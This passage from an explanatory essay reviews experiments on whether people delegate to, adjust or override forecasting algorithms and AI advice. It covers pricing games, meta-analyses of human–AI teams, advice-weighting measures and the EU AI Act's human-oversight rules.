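Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome but not greater control. This explains why so many people choose the algorithm even when they can adjust its forecast only slightly, and why allowing larger adjustments persuades hardly any more of them. It also implies that people value a small amount of control highly but place almost no value on having more.

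People who can improve the forecasts benefit from being allowed to adjust them, so accuracy is one alternative explanation. But it can't explain the effect of the tightest cap unless people greatly overestimated what such small corrections could do. Someone who used a 2-percentile allowance perfectly could reduce their average error by at most 2 percentiles, and the bonus in that experiment changed by only 10 cents for every 5 percentiles. For most people, the right to adjust was therefore worth little or nothing.

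People may instead have wanted their work to count. Participants who accepted the fixed model still had to study 20 students and enter 20 forecasts without seeing the model's, and none of their forecasts affected their pay. Those who accepted an adjustable model saw each of its forecasts and entered a number that did affect their pay. Letting people adjust a forecast by up to 2 percentiles is enough to make their work count, and raising the limit to 10 can't add much, so this explanation predicts the same pattern as a wish for some control.

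The German experiment offers weak support for this motive. Students who could influence the computer's inputs had some control, but their own ten forecasts still did not count, and adoption rose less. At work, people who delegate a forecast usually no longer have to make it themselves, so the motive might disappear outside the laboratory.

The wording of the options could also have affected people's choices. People offered the fixed model chose between "Use only the statistical model's estimated percentiles" and using only their own. In the other groups, the option to use the model left out "only" and included adjusting its estimates "if need be". That may have sounded like a sensible compromise, whatever the size of the cap. Participants also had to type a sentence describing their rules, which for the fixed model included being unable to change its estimates.

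No participant in the three published experiments chose between more control and less, so the experiments did not directly test the claim that people don't want greater control. Participants who were told they could adjust forecasts by up to 2 percentiles heard of no other limit, so they had little reason to think this one was strict. The third experiment offered some people limited adjustments and others unlimited adjustments, but it offered nobody both. If people could choose their own limit, many might choose a high one.

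People left much of their allowance unused, which is the best evidence that they did not want more control. But the average adjustment can fall below the cap even when the cap often limits people, if they leave some forecasts alone and push others to the limit. People used about half of a 10-percentile allowance and two-thirds of a 2-percentile one, which suggests that the tighter cap limited them more often. In the first experiment, people with no cap also moved considerably further from the model's forecasts than people with one. People may even have taken the cap as a guide to how large a reasonable correction was.

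The experiments provide good evidence that letting people adjust a model's forecasts slightly makes more of them commit to using it. They provide much weaker evidence that people would be indifferent to being allowed larger adjustments.

### The missing experiment

In all the experiments where people chose between a model and their own forecasts, those who declined the model never saw its forecasts. This can't explain why the adjustable model was more popular than the fixed one, since declining had the same consequence in both groups. But it affects how accurate each group's forecasts were and how closely they followed the model's.

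The free-use group doesn't help separate the effect of control from the effect of access to the forecasts, because its members both saw the forecasts and had no choice to make. An experiment that separates the two would need four groups, all choosing between the model and their own forecasts.

| | Those who decline don't see the forecasts | Those who decline see the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Model can't be changed | Tested | Missing |
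| Model can be changed by up to 10 percentiles | Tested | Missing |

The figures from the first experiment give a rough idea of what the missing groups might show. Suppose people made the same choices as before, but those who declined the model could see its forecasts and stayed as close to them as the free-use group did. The average distance from the model would be about 5.6 percentiles with the fixed model (68% of people at 8.18 and the rest at zero) and about 5.5 with the adjustable one. The gap between the groups, roughly 4.6 percentiles in the earlier estimate, would almost disappear, even though 32% of people had accepted the fixed model and 76% the adjustable one.

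This is probably too favourable to access, because people who decline a model are likely to follow it less than average, even when they can see its forecasts. If they stayed 12 percentiles away instead of 8.18, the averages would be about 8.2 and 6.5. The right to adjust would still bring people closer to the model, but by much less than the original experiment suggests.

People's choices would also change, since someone who cares only about accuracy should then almost always decline the model. If many people still accepted the fixed model, they might be trying to save effort or to protect themselves from their own bad adjustments. If adoption stayed much higher for the adjustable model than for the fixed one, accuracy could not explain the difference, because people who declined would have even more freedom to adjust. The difference might instead come from the wording or from people's wish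 to have their work count.

To help separate these remaining motives, the researchers could describe the options in matching words and excuse people who accept the fixed model from making forecasts that nobody will use.

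## Experiments that set full delegation against advice open to override

In two experiments, researchers offered some participants an algorithm whose output was final, and offered others the same algorithm with an unlimited right to override it. More people chose the algorithm when they could override it, but they then changed its output often and, on average, did worse than people who could not change it. One of the experiments was a game between competing firms, where a right to override can harm the person who holds it.

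### The pricing game

In the experiment by Normann and colleagues, 300 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam played in pairs as firms selling the same product. In every round, both firms chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 computerised customers bought from the cheaper firm if its price was 4 or less. Firms with equal prices split the customers evenly, so two firms that charged 4 earned 120 each. If one charged 3 and the other 4, the cheaper firm earned 180 and its rival earned nothing. After each round there was a 95% chance that the game would continue, so undercutting a rival could start a long price war. Participants played five games and changed rivals between games.

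The algorithm had learned a simple rule by playing simulated games against other algorithms. It charges 4 in the first round and continues to do so as long as both firms charge 4. After any other result it charges 1, and it returns to 4 only once both firms have charged 1 in the same round. A rival who undercuts it earns 180 in that round but at most 30 in the next, by matching its price of 1. That averages 105 a round, less than the 120 from cooperating.

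A third of the participants had no algorithm and set all their own prices. Another third decided before each game whether to let the algorithm set every price in it. The rest also decided before each game whether to use the algorithm, but if they did, they could override its suggested price in any round. Everyone played practice games against the algorithm first. People who delegated still had to click through each round, so delegating saved them no time.

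Adoption averaged 53% when the algorithm was binding and 82% when participants could override it. Adoption fell in both groups, by about 5 percentage points per game when the algorithm was binding and about 2 points when it could be overridden. When the algorithm suggested a price of 4, adopters who could override it charged 4 only 50% to 79% of the time, depending on the game.

| Who adopted the algorithm | Profit per round, binding | Profit per round, open to override |
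|---|---|---|
| Both firms | 120 each | 69 each |
| One firm | 57 for the adopter, 95 for the rival | 61 for the adopter, 61 for the rival |
| Neither firm | 50 each | 70 each |

If adopters and non-adopters met at random, these figures imply average earnings of about 83 a round when the algorithm was binding and about 66 when firms could override it. The override group earned less even though many more of its firms adopted the algorithm, because two adopters who could override it made only 57% of what two bound adopters made.

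The overrides hurt participants, who earned money from their profits, but benefited customers, because the firms profited by keeping prices high. In the last game, customers faced an average price of about 3.1 with no algorithm, 2.7 with the binding one and 2.2 with the one participants could override.

### What adoption shows when overriding is free

Participants who could override the algorithm had nothing to lose by adopting it, even if they thought its rule was useless. Its suggestions might also help them predict a rival who was using the same algorithm. An adoption rate of 82% is therefore compatible with a low opinion of the algorithm, and it is harder to explain why the other 18% declined it.

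A better comparison is how often participants charged the price the algorithm chose. With the binding algorithm, 53% did, because everyone who adopted it had to follow it. Of the participants who could override the algorithm, 82% adopted it. These adopters followed a suggested price of 4 between 50% and 79% of the time, or 41% to 65% of all participants in that group. When the algorithm suggested a price of 1, adopters charged more than that 32% to 43% of the time, so at most 47% to 56% of all participants in the group followed it. These figures are rough because adoption and adherence varied between games, but they suggest that the algorithm influenced prices about as much in both groups, despite the 29-point gap in adoption.

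Adherence is an imperfect measure of trust in this game too. A participant who expects the rival to charge 3 will expect to earn nothing that round by following a suggestion of 4, however good they think the rule is. Their override may show distrust of the rival rather than of the algorithm.

The algorithm keeps suggesting the low price of 1 until both firms charge it in the same round, which takes a single round if both follow the algorithm. Participants who charged more, perhaps hoping to restore cooperation, unintentionally kept the algorithm suggesting 1. These phases lasted 1.9 rounds on average, and 3.1 rounds when only one firm had adopted the algorithm. One lasted 21 rounds. The rule works badly when firms follow it only some of the time, so an algorithm that works well when it decides alone may be a poor adviser.

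Normann and colleagues interpret the overrides as a form of algorithm aversion, in which people accept the algorithm in principle but reject particular suggestions. Reasonable doubts about what the rival would do could also explain the overrides, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Why a firm might want to be bound

In the two-forecast model, a free right to adjust never harms someone who uses it well, but it can when another person responds to what they expect the holder to do. A firm bound to the algorithm will certainly punish undercutting and then go back to 4. A rival who knows this can charge 4 and count on earning 120. If the firm can override the algorithm, the rival can't count on the punishment or the return to 4, because adopting the algorithm doesn't commit the firm to either.

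Committing to the algorithm helps only if rivals notice, and in this experiment they did. After each game, participants estimated the chance that their rival had used the algorithm, and could earn money for accuracy. When the algorithm was binding, the average estimate was 81% if the rival had used it and 38% if not. When participants could override it, adopters behaved so much like everyone else that rivals could barely identify them, and the averages were 59% and 46%.

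Being easy to recognise also made bound firms easy to attack. In 44 of the 127 games between a bound firm and a rival who set prices by hand, the rival repeatedly undercut the algorithm, then matched its price of 1 so that it went back to 4. The bound firms earned about 21 a round in these games, compared with about 90 in the others. The rivals also lost money this way, earning 105 a round instead of 120. Because the rivals had practised against the algorithm and had information about its past results, Normann and colleagues conclude that they cared more about beating the other firm than about earning the most. Only 27% of the participants who had declined the algorithm cooperated with it consistently.

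A participant who had lost money this way had a good reason to set prices by hand in the next game, even if they thought the rule was just as good as before. This probably explains much of the fall in adoption. On average, delegating still earned more whatever the rival did (120 against 95 if the rival delegated, 57 against 50 if not). But in each game, between 44% and 76% of bound firms facing a manual rival earned less than the average for two manual firms, so many participants' own results suggested that delegating was worse.

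The averages may not reflect the algorithm's effect alone, because participants chose whether to adopt it. When both firms in the binding group played manually, they earned an average of only 50 each. Participants who were never offered an algorithm also played the same game manually, but their average price of about 2.8 implies a profit of about 83. Those who turned the algorithm down may already have been more aggressive, or they may have spent the first rounds testing whether they faced an algorithm, which could disrupt cooperation with a human.

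In a market with rivals, one person may refuse to delegate for fear of being exploited, and another may delegate to show rivals that they are committed to the algorithm's decisions. Both can do so whatever they think of the algorithm's quality. The student task and the other forecasting experiments avoid this complication because nobody else's behaviour depended on whether a participant had delegated.

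### Choosing between an algorithm and a person

Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova ran the second experiment, which they describe in *Putting a human in the loop*. Their 292 participants, most of them students at ETH Zurich, forecast the maths percentiles of American high-school students from the same nine facts as in the 2016 student task. Before each of four blocks of five forecasts, they chose to get forecasts from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and selected the human forecasts to be within 2 percentiles of the model's. Some participants had to accept the chosen source's forecast, while the others could change it as much as they liked.

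Participants could not choose to work alone, so anyone who would have refused both sources was still counted as choosing one of them. The experiment therefore shows which source people prefer when they have to use one, but not how willing they are to give up the decision.

The right to adjust raised the algorithm's share of choices from 66% to about 73%, but the groups also differed in another way. Participants who could adjust the forecasts knew in advance that 40% of the time they would get the source they had not chosen. The researchers set it up this way to test whether people work better with a source they prefer, and found no good evidence that they do. But it also made the choice matter less in this group, which could have affected how people chose.

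Participants who could adjust forecasts changed 63% of them. Their changes made the forecasts slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for participants who could not adjust them. Yet those who could make adjustments were more confident in the forecasts they submitted, rating their confidence at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who could not.

Letting people adjust the algorithm's forecasts lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentiles. Getting more people to use the algorithm could not make up for that loss in this experiment, because the human forecasts were just as good. It could if the algorithm were better than the people. If only 7 in 100 more people chose it, the algorithm would have to be about 9 percentiles more accurate than they are to offset the harm from everyone's adjustments. If 25 in 100 more people chose it, which is roughly the rise in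 the experiments that allowed limited changes, an advantage of 2 or 3 percentiles would be enough. Allowing adjustments helps much more when the people it persuades to use the algorithm would otherwise have forecast badly on their own.

The two measures of reliance also suggest different strengths of preference for the algorithm. Participants who could adjust forecasts chose the algorithm nearly three times as often as they chose the person. But they were equally likely to change a forecast from either source, and when they did, they moved the person's forecasts only slightly further than the algorithm's (11.4 percentiles against 10.5). A slight preference is enough to settle a choice between two equally accurate sources, so a large majority for the algorithm doesn't mean that anyone trusted it much more.

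Sele and Chugunova were most concerned about large errors, so they looked separately at the least accurate quarter of forecasts, which were off by at least 26 percentiles. Participants changed 60% of these and 64% of the others. When they made a change, they moved the very inaccurate forecasts by 9.6 percentiles and the others by 11.3. Participants therefore did not provide the safeguard against large errors that many people expect from a human supervisor.

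But these participants had little chance of spotting the large errors. They had the same nine facts as the model and never learned any results. When the model is wrong by 26 percentiles or more, the student has usually done much better or worse than those facts suggest, which someone with only those facts can't predict. The student's own teacher might do far better. The experiment is good evidence that a right to override doesn't help people who know nothing beyond what the model is given, but weak evidence about supervisors who know more.

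### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) shows how typical these losses are by combining 106 experiments that each measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after getting the AI's input. The review expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

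In October 2026, the same researchers published a larger review, which AI agents carry out and update as new experiments appear (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). It covers only generative AI, such as chatbots, while the earlier review covered mostly other kinds of AI. The two reviews have almost no experiments in common.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Results combined | 370 from 106 experiments | 1,955 from 420 papers |
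| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Both reviews find that, on average, people do better at a task with AI help than without it, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Only 171 of the results in the 2026 review allow the second comparison, because most experiments with generative AI never test the AI alone. Results vary so much between experiments that neither average is a good prediction for any particular system.

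The 2024 review separates experiments by whether the person or the AI did better alone. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Because people nearly always had the final say, this is close to a direct estimate of how much their overrides worsened results compared with full delegation. When the person was better, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46.

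Two tasks from one of the experiments show the contrast. The AI was right 73% of the time in each.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on the AI. They may be right, but the two-forecast model offers a simpler explanation. Suppose someone always gives the algorithm a weight of 0.3, and the correlation between their errors and the algorithm's is 0.4. If their own error spread is 20 and the algorithm's is 25, the combined forecast has a spread of about 18.3, which is better than either alone. If the spreads are swapped, as in the main example, the same weighting does slightly worse than the algorithm alone. A person who gives their own opinion too much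 weight would therefore produce the pattern in the review without being any better at judging individual cases. The comparison is only suggestive, because most of the reviewed tasks were choices between fixed options rather than numerical forecasts.

The 2026 result shows the loss again with newer systems, which counts against some earlier evidence that the losses were disappearing. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the human oversight of AI, points out that the 2024 review found no overall effect in either direction when limited to experiments from 2022 and 2023. The 2026 loss isn't clearly larger than before, because the margins of error of the two estimates overlap.

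The newer review also has weaknesses. AI agents found the papers, decided which to include and extracted the figures. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and an AI model from a different family audited the work. The review includes only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish, so most of the AI systems tested are probably weaker than those people use now. If AI keeps improving faster than the people who work with it, more tasks will fall into the group where overrides did harm.

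Dividing up the work may avoid the loss. Only three experiments in the 2024 review assigned the person and the AI separate parts of a task in advance. They showed a gain of 0.22, but with so few results the true effect could range from a sizeable loss to a large gain. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations in which the person and the AI handled different parts did better on both comparisons. Experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways, so the division may not have caused the improvement. The pattern does fit the fact-checking experiment described earlier, in which the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where its confidence was high.

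Neither review measured adoption, so they don't show how many people would have refused to use an AI they weren't allowed to overrule. They show only what happens once people are working with one.

### The legal right to override

In some areas, the law is about to settle the choice between these designs. The European Union's AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the makers of such systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to stop the system. The makers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For some systems that identify people from biometric data such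 as their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved its start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as those above, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready, so companies shouldn't plan on a further delay.

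Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. While the amendment was still under negotiation, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quoted Laura Caroli, a former negotiator of the Act, who warned that a hiring system sold before December 2027 might stay outside the rules indefinitely. For years to come, some employers may therefore use systems that guarantee staff a right to override, while others use older systems without that guarantee.

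*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) is the best-known criticism of such rules. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for human involvement to be "meaningful".

The most influential restriction is Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based only on automated processing. Green argues that an organisation can avoid a rule like this by having someone approve each decision without really considering it. Green also argues that requiring real discretion doesn't solve the problem, because most research shows that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they follow bad advice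 and overrule good advice.

Green also objects that the right to override makes poor algorithms look acceptable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, for example, allowed judges to use COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, when deciding sentences. The court acknowledged that the tool was imperfect but allowed it because judges could decide how much weight to give it. If judges can't tell when the score is wrong, their discretion is not a safeguard, and they take the blame for errors that the tool's makers and buyers should answer for.

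The experiments support part of this. Participants in Zurich used their discretion freely and made the forecasts worse. This is also a problem for Article 14, which addresses relying too much on a machine but not overruling it when it is right. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the duty to make people aware of automation bias is hard to enforce. It also argues that the Act places this duty mainly on the makers of AI systems and so neglects other causes of the bias, such as a system's design and the conditions in which people use it.

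The 2024 review gives Green less support. Green complains that many of the algorithms governments use are inaccurate, but in the review, when the AI performed worse than people, people with the final say did better than either people or the AI alone. Human oversight may therefore work best for the poor algorithms that worry Green most. This result may not carry over to government, because officials with many cases often can't give each one the attention that participants in an experiment can.

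Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, respond to Green that the evidence is mixed, since human operators have caught machine errors in some studies. They give four conditions a supervisor must meet to reduce risks. The supervisor must be able to change what happens, know enough about the situation to see what needs changing, be in a fit state to act, and want to prevent harm. A person watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, for example, may not be in a fit state to act because the job is too dull to hold their attention.

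On this account, the Zurich participants could enter any number but knew too little to use that freedom well. A stronger right to override would not have helped them, but information that the model lacked might have. Article 14 covers part of what supervisors need to know, since it requires that they be able to understand a system's limits and interpret its output, but it can't ensure that they have information about the case that the system lacks.

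Sterz and colleagues also describe a method that limits the human's choice. The machine produces a set of possible answers that is very likely to contain the right one. If the set contains only one answer, that answer becomes the decision. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. In some tasks, this has produced more accurate decisions than letting people choose any answer. It works much like a cap on adjustments, except that the range widens when the machine's prediction is less certain. A strict reading of Article 14 might rule this method out for high-risk uses, since the supervisor must be able to disregard the output altogether.

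Green wants to keep people involved in decisions, and proposes that a public body should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its staff can oversee it, and get approval after a public review. For the evidence to be convincing, the body would need to test its own staff on the kind of cases it handles, and compare the staff alone, the algorithm alone, and the two together.

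Such a test would have to count the serious errors that staff catch and those they introduce, as well as average accuracy. Article 14 exists to prevent harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that keeping a person involved can make sense even if that person lowers average performance, provided they prevent rare but very damaging mistakes.

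## Experiments in which everyone sees the algorithm's advice

In most of the experiments described so far, people who turned the algorithm down could not use its forecasts. Psychologists who study advice-taking instead show everyone the advice and measure how far each person's estimate moves towards it. In these experiments, people often rely substantially on algorithms, sometimes even on ones that perform worse than they do. A few researchers have directly compared choosing an algorithm with taking its advice, using the same kind of task or the same people.

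### Measuring how far people move

The weight on advice compares people's estimates before and after they see the advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one of Logg and colleagues' tasks, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. If someone first guessed 150 pounds, saw advice of 163 and changed their guess to 156, they moved 6 of the 13 pounds between their first guess and the advice, which is a weight on advice of 46%.

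The formula works badly when the first estimate is close to the advice. If someone's first guess was 163, the formula divides by zero, even if the advice made that person much more confident. If they started at 162, moving up one pound counts as 100%. Results can also fall outside the range of 0 to 100%. Moving from 150 to 170 gives 154%, and moving from 150 to 145 gives −38%. Logg and colleagues recorded values above 100% as 100% and values below 0% as 0%. This stops a few odd answers from distorting the average, but it treats people who moved away from the advice like people who ignored it.

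The average weight people give to advice may also match almost nobody's actual response. Himmelstein (2022), in *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice*, reports that across three studies people revised their forecasts only about half the time, although the advice would have improved accuracy on average. If the average weight in such a study were 30%, people would have moved an average of 60% of the way toward the advice when they did revise.

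The formula also requires a first estimate, so researchers can't apply it to people who see the advice first, such as the free-use group in the 2016 student task.

### Algorithm appreciation

Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation in all five experiments below. In the first three, the advice was an average of many earlier participants' estimates, so the researchers could truthfully attribute the same numbers to people or to an algorithm.

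| Task | Participants | Weight on an algorithm's advice | Weight on human advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 45% | 30% |
| Songs' positions in next week's chart | 215 | 37% | 21% |
| How attractive one stranger would find another | 286 | 38% | 26% |
| The man's weight again | 102 | 50% | 35% |
| A person's age | 671 | 34% | 24% |

The algorithm label raised the weight people gave the advice by 10 to 16 percentage points in every experiment, even for romantic attraction, where many people would expect a human adviser to do better. The first three experiments are the fairest comparison, because the human adviser in the last two was a single participant, whom people could reasonably expect an algorithm to outperform.

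Specialists had not expected these results. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, recruited partly through a mailing list for the study of judgment, to predict how much weight participants in the attraction task would give to human and algorithmic advice. On average, the researchers expected human advice to get 14 points more weight than the algorithm's.

Another experiment compared 70 people working in US national security with 301 laypeople from an online panel. Both groups guessed the man's weight and forecast three events, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. Laypeople again relied more on the algorithm than on human advisers, but the professionals relied little on either. Among participants given the algorithm's advice, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the laypeople's. This is weak evidence that ignoring algorithms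 generally makes experts less accurate, because there were only three events, and one of them happened after the advice put its chance at 12%.

In the age experiment, participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the human adviser's, but far less than its accuracy warranted. Calling this "algorithm appreciation" can be misleading, because measured against the ideal weight, the same result is algorithm aversion. Participants knew that the algorithm drew on 314 people's estimates and that the human adviser was one person picked at random from the same pool. Someone with no special skill should average their own guess with one other person's, giving it a weight of 50%, but should give an average of 314 guesses nearly all the weight. Participants fell 26 percentage points short of the ideal weight for the person and 66 points short for the algorithm.

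### When a choice replaces the weight

In one experiment, Logg and colleagues measured which estimate participants chose, instead of how much weight they gave the advice. They used the 2015 airline task and did not show anyone the model's past performance. Before seeing any facts about the state, the 403 participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was their own estimate, 66% chose the algorithm, compared with 88% when it was another participant's.

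Both groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, with average ratings of 3.72 and 3.80. The 22-point gap therefore came from what people could choose instead of the algorithm, since they had more confidence in their own estimates (2.86) than in a stranger's (2.53). Some may also have wanted their own estimate to count.

In the two-forecast model, a person should bet on the algorithm exactly when they should give its forecast more than 50% of the weight, because both depend on whose errors have the smaller spread. The two-thirds who chose the algorithm over themselves should therefore have moved more than halfway towards its advice if they had seen it. The average weights of 34% to 50% in the advice-taking experiments look low by that standard, although the tasks and participants differed. Logg and colleagues point to research showing that people cling to their intuitive judgments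 even when they recognise that another answer is more likely to be right. Participants in the airline task chose before forming an estimate, so they had none to cling to. A choice may therefore overstate, as well as understate, how far people will follow an algorithm's advice.

The method can even make a finding appear to reverse. As described at the start, feedback on results seemed to have one effect when people forecast from a list of facts and the opposite effect when they extended a series of past values. The effects no longer seemed opposite once Harvey and De Baets had people choose between forecasts in the second kind of task too.

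Beliefs about accuracy can't easily explain why the method would matter so much. In the two-forecast model, feedback that makes someone switch from the algorithm to their own forecasts should also reduce the weight they give its advice from above 50% to below 50%. Group results could still diverge if feedback affected some people much more than others. Feedback may also affect people differently when they have just written down their own forecast, because their own error is then easier to notice. Researchers could test this by running the list-of-facts task with first estimates and advice, and checking whether the effect of feedback reverses there as well.

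In a second experiment, Harvey and De Baets found that showing people how accurate each source was could eliminate the effects of feedback. This suggests that people had been using the few results they saw to estimate accuracy. In two further experiments, the labels on the forecasts also influenced people's choices.

Himmelstein and Budescu compared people's stated preferences with how they revised their forecasts. Participants forecasting geopolitical events said they preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics. When the researchers offered a hybrid of the two, people preferred it in both areas. None of these preferences affected how persuasive the advice was. People responded mainly to how far the advice was from their first forecast and how confident the adviser was compared with them.

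In *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation*, people had to pick an adviser before they received any advice, but their choice made no difference to how they revised their answers. This gives some reason to doubt that the earlier participants would have taken their preferences more seriously if they had needed to act on them. Having the hybrid available did not make people more accurate either.

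A slight preference can settle a choice between two sources, as in the Zurich experiment, but revising a forecast means comparing the advice with one's own view. Someone can think two advisers nearly equal while doubting both, which helps explain these results. When advice cost something in the same experiments, people asked for it more selectively and gained more accuracy when they did ask, so a request for free advice may be a poor sign that someone intends to use it.

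### Relying on a poor algorithm

Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, had the same people both delegate and adjust. 288 students at Osaka University looked at a year of a stock's prices and forecast the price 30 days later. They then saw an algorithm's forecast. For ten stocks, they had to submit either their own forecast or the algorithm's, and for another ten they could submit any number.

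The researchers told some participants that the algorithm was off by 4.9% on average and others that it was off by 18.4%. Some participants also made ten practice forecasts and learned their own average error, which was about 8%. A third of all participants also saw the algorithm's practice results.

| What participants knew | Algorithm | How often they chose its forecast | Weight on its forecast when free to enter any number |
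|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's stated error only | Good | 62% | 52% |
| Algorithm's stated error only | Poor | 48% | 47% |
| Own practice results too | Good | 48% | 44% |
| Own practice results too | Poor | 20% | 17% |
| Both sets of practice results | Good | 55% | 48% |
| Both sets of practice results | Poor | 28% | 17% |

The two measures are never more than 11 points apart. Tse and colleagues avoid comparing them directly because the stocks differed between the two tasks. Still, the similarity suggests that measuring reliance with an either-or choice does not by itself give a very different result. These participants chose separately for each stock after seeing both forecasts, whereas people in the student task had to commit to 20 forecasts they had not seen.

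Without practice, participants who could enter any number gave the good and poor algorithms nearly the same weight, even though the poor one's stated error was almost four times as large. They didn't know how large their own errors would be, so they couldn't compare the algorithm's accuracy with their own. Telling staff how accurate an algorithm is may therefore have little effect on how much they rely on it unless the organisation also tells them how accurate their own forecasts are.

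Learning their own results made participants rely much less on the poor algorithm, but they still relied on it too much. In the either-or task, those who knew only their own practice results had an average error of 6.6% before choosing between their forecasts and the algorithm's, and 7.8% afterward. Participants who could enter any number also made their forecasts worse.

Putting some weight on a less accurate source can be sensible, but 17% was probably too much. If average errors are a fair guide to error spreads, the best weight on an algorithm with an error of 18.4% would be about 16% for someone with an error of 8% if their errors were unrelated, but only 2% if the errors had a correlation of 0.4. Unexpected news about a company would usually make both the participant's forecast and the algorithm's wrong, so the best weight was probably close to zero.

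Practice also reduced how often people chose the good algorithm, from 62% to 48%, although they had just learned that it was more accurate than they were. Tse and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. But they also suggest that people without practice expected their own errors to be larger than 8%. If so, practice improved people's opinion of their own accuracy, and they could have relied on the algorithm less without disliking it.

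### The same weight in every case

People can also give an algorithm's advice about the right weight on average and still misjudge it in individual cases. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong call using one fixed weight "naïve advice-weighting". In INFORMS's *The Indispensable Human in the Age of AI*, the researchers report that people tend to do this unless explicitly prompted to do otherwise. The researchers think people don't appreciate that an AI can be excellent in some cases and fail badly in others.

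An average weight can hide this mistake completely. The manager in the two-forecast model should give the algorithm a weight of 0.69 in ordinary cases and 0.2 when they have inside information. If they have inside information in one case out of five, the ideal average is about 0.59. A manager who used 0.59 every time would match that average, but would give the algorithm about three times as much weight as it should get when they had inside information. To detect this, researchers have to give participants private information in only some cases and compare the weights with and without it.

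The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). They also ignored the overlap between the two, which leads to the double counting described earlier. The first mistake lowers reliance on the AI and the second can raise it too far, so the same radiologist could rely on the AI too little in one case and too much in the next. The researchers concluded that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

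### Seeing the advice before or after judging

Advice-taking experiments usually ask people for an estimate before showing them the advice, but many workplaces show the advice first. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, software that assesses whether prisoners in Catalonia are likely to reoffend. Officials see its assessment first, then confirm or change it.

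In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI also gave a rating, which matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half the participants confirmed or changed the AI's rating before giving their own judgment, while the others gave their own judgment first.

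When the AI was wrong, 66.2% of participants who had not yet seen its rating judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had. When the AI was right, 63.2% of participants who had seen its rating first judged both cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who had not.

Judging first did little to protect people from the wrong rating. After seeing it, only 43.2% of those who had judged first were correct when they confirmed or changed their answer, which was not detectably better than the 34.2% in the other group at the same step.

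Yet only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong rating. Another 67 rejected it but settled on "medium", which was also wrong. A researcher who counted only acceptances would have concluded that the AI had little influence. In a second experiment, 260 people rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI's rating pointed to guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's rating gave an average of 18, and those who had already seen it gave an average of 28.

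Agudo and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments in which people did better when they made a judgement before seeing the algorithm's advice. Green and Chen asked people to predict how defendants would behave before trial. People were most accurate when they made a prediction, saw the algorithm's and then made another. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the AI's suggestion was incorrect, people who answered before seeing it did better, and followed it less, than those who saw it first. If this pattern is general, the usual advice-taking experiment may understate how much people rely on algorithms in workplaces where they see the output first.

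### Taking advice to avoid blame

People may also follow advice because it gives them someone to blame. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch tested this in *Managerial advice-taking* by asking 143 managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland to forecast a company's sales of walking aids. The managers saw a recommended forecast from either a marketing expert or an AI and could change it. The researchers deliberately made the recommendation poor by using a method that lags behind rising sales.

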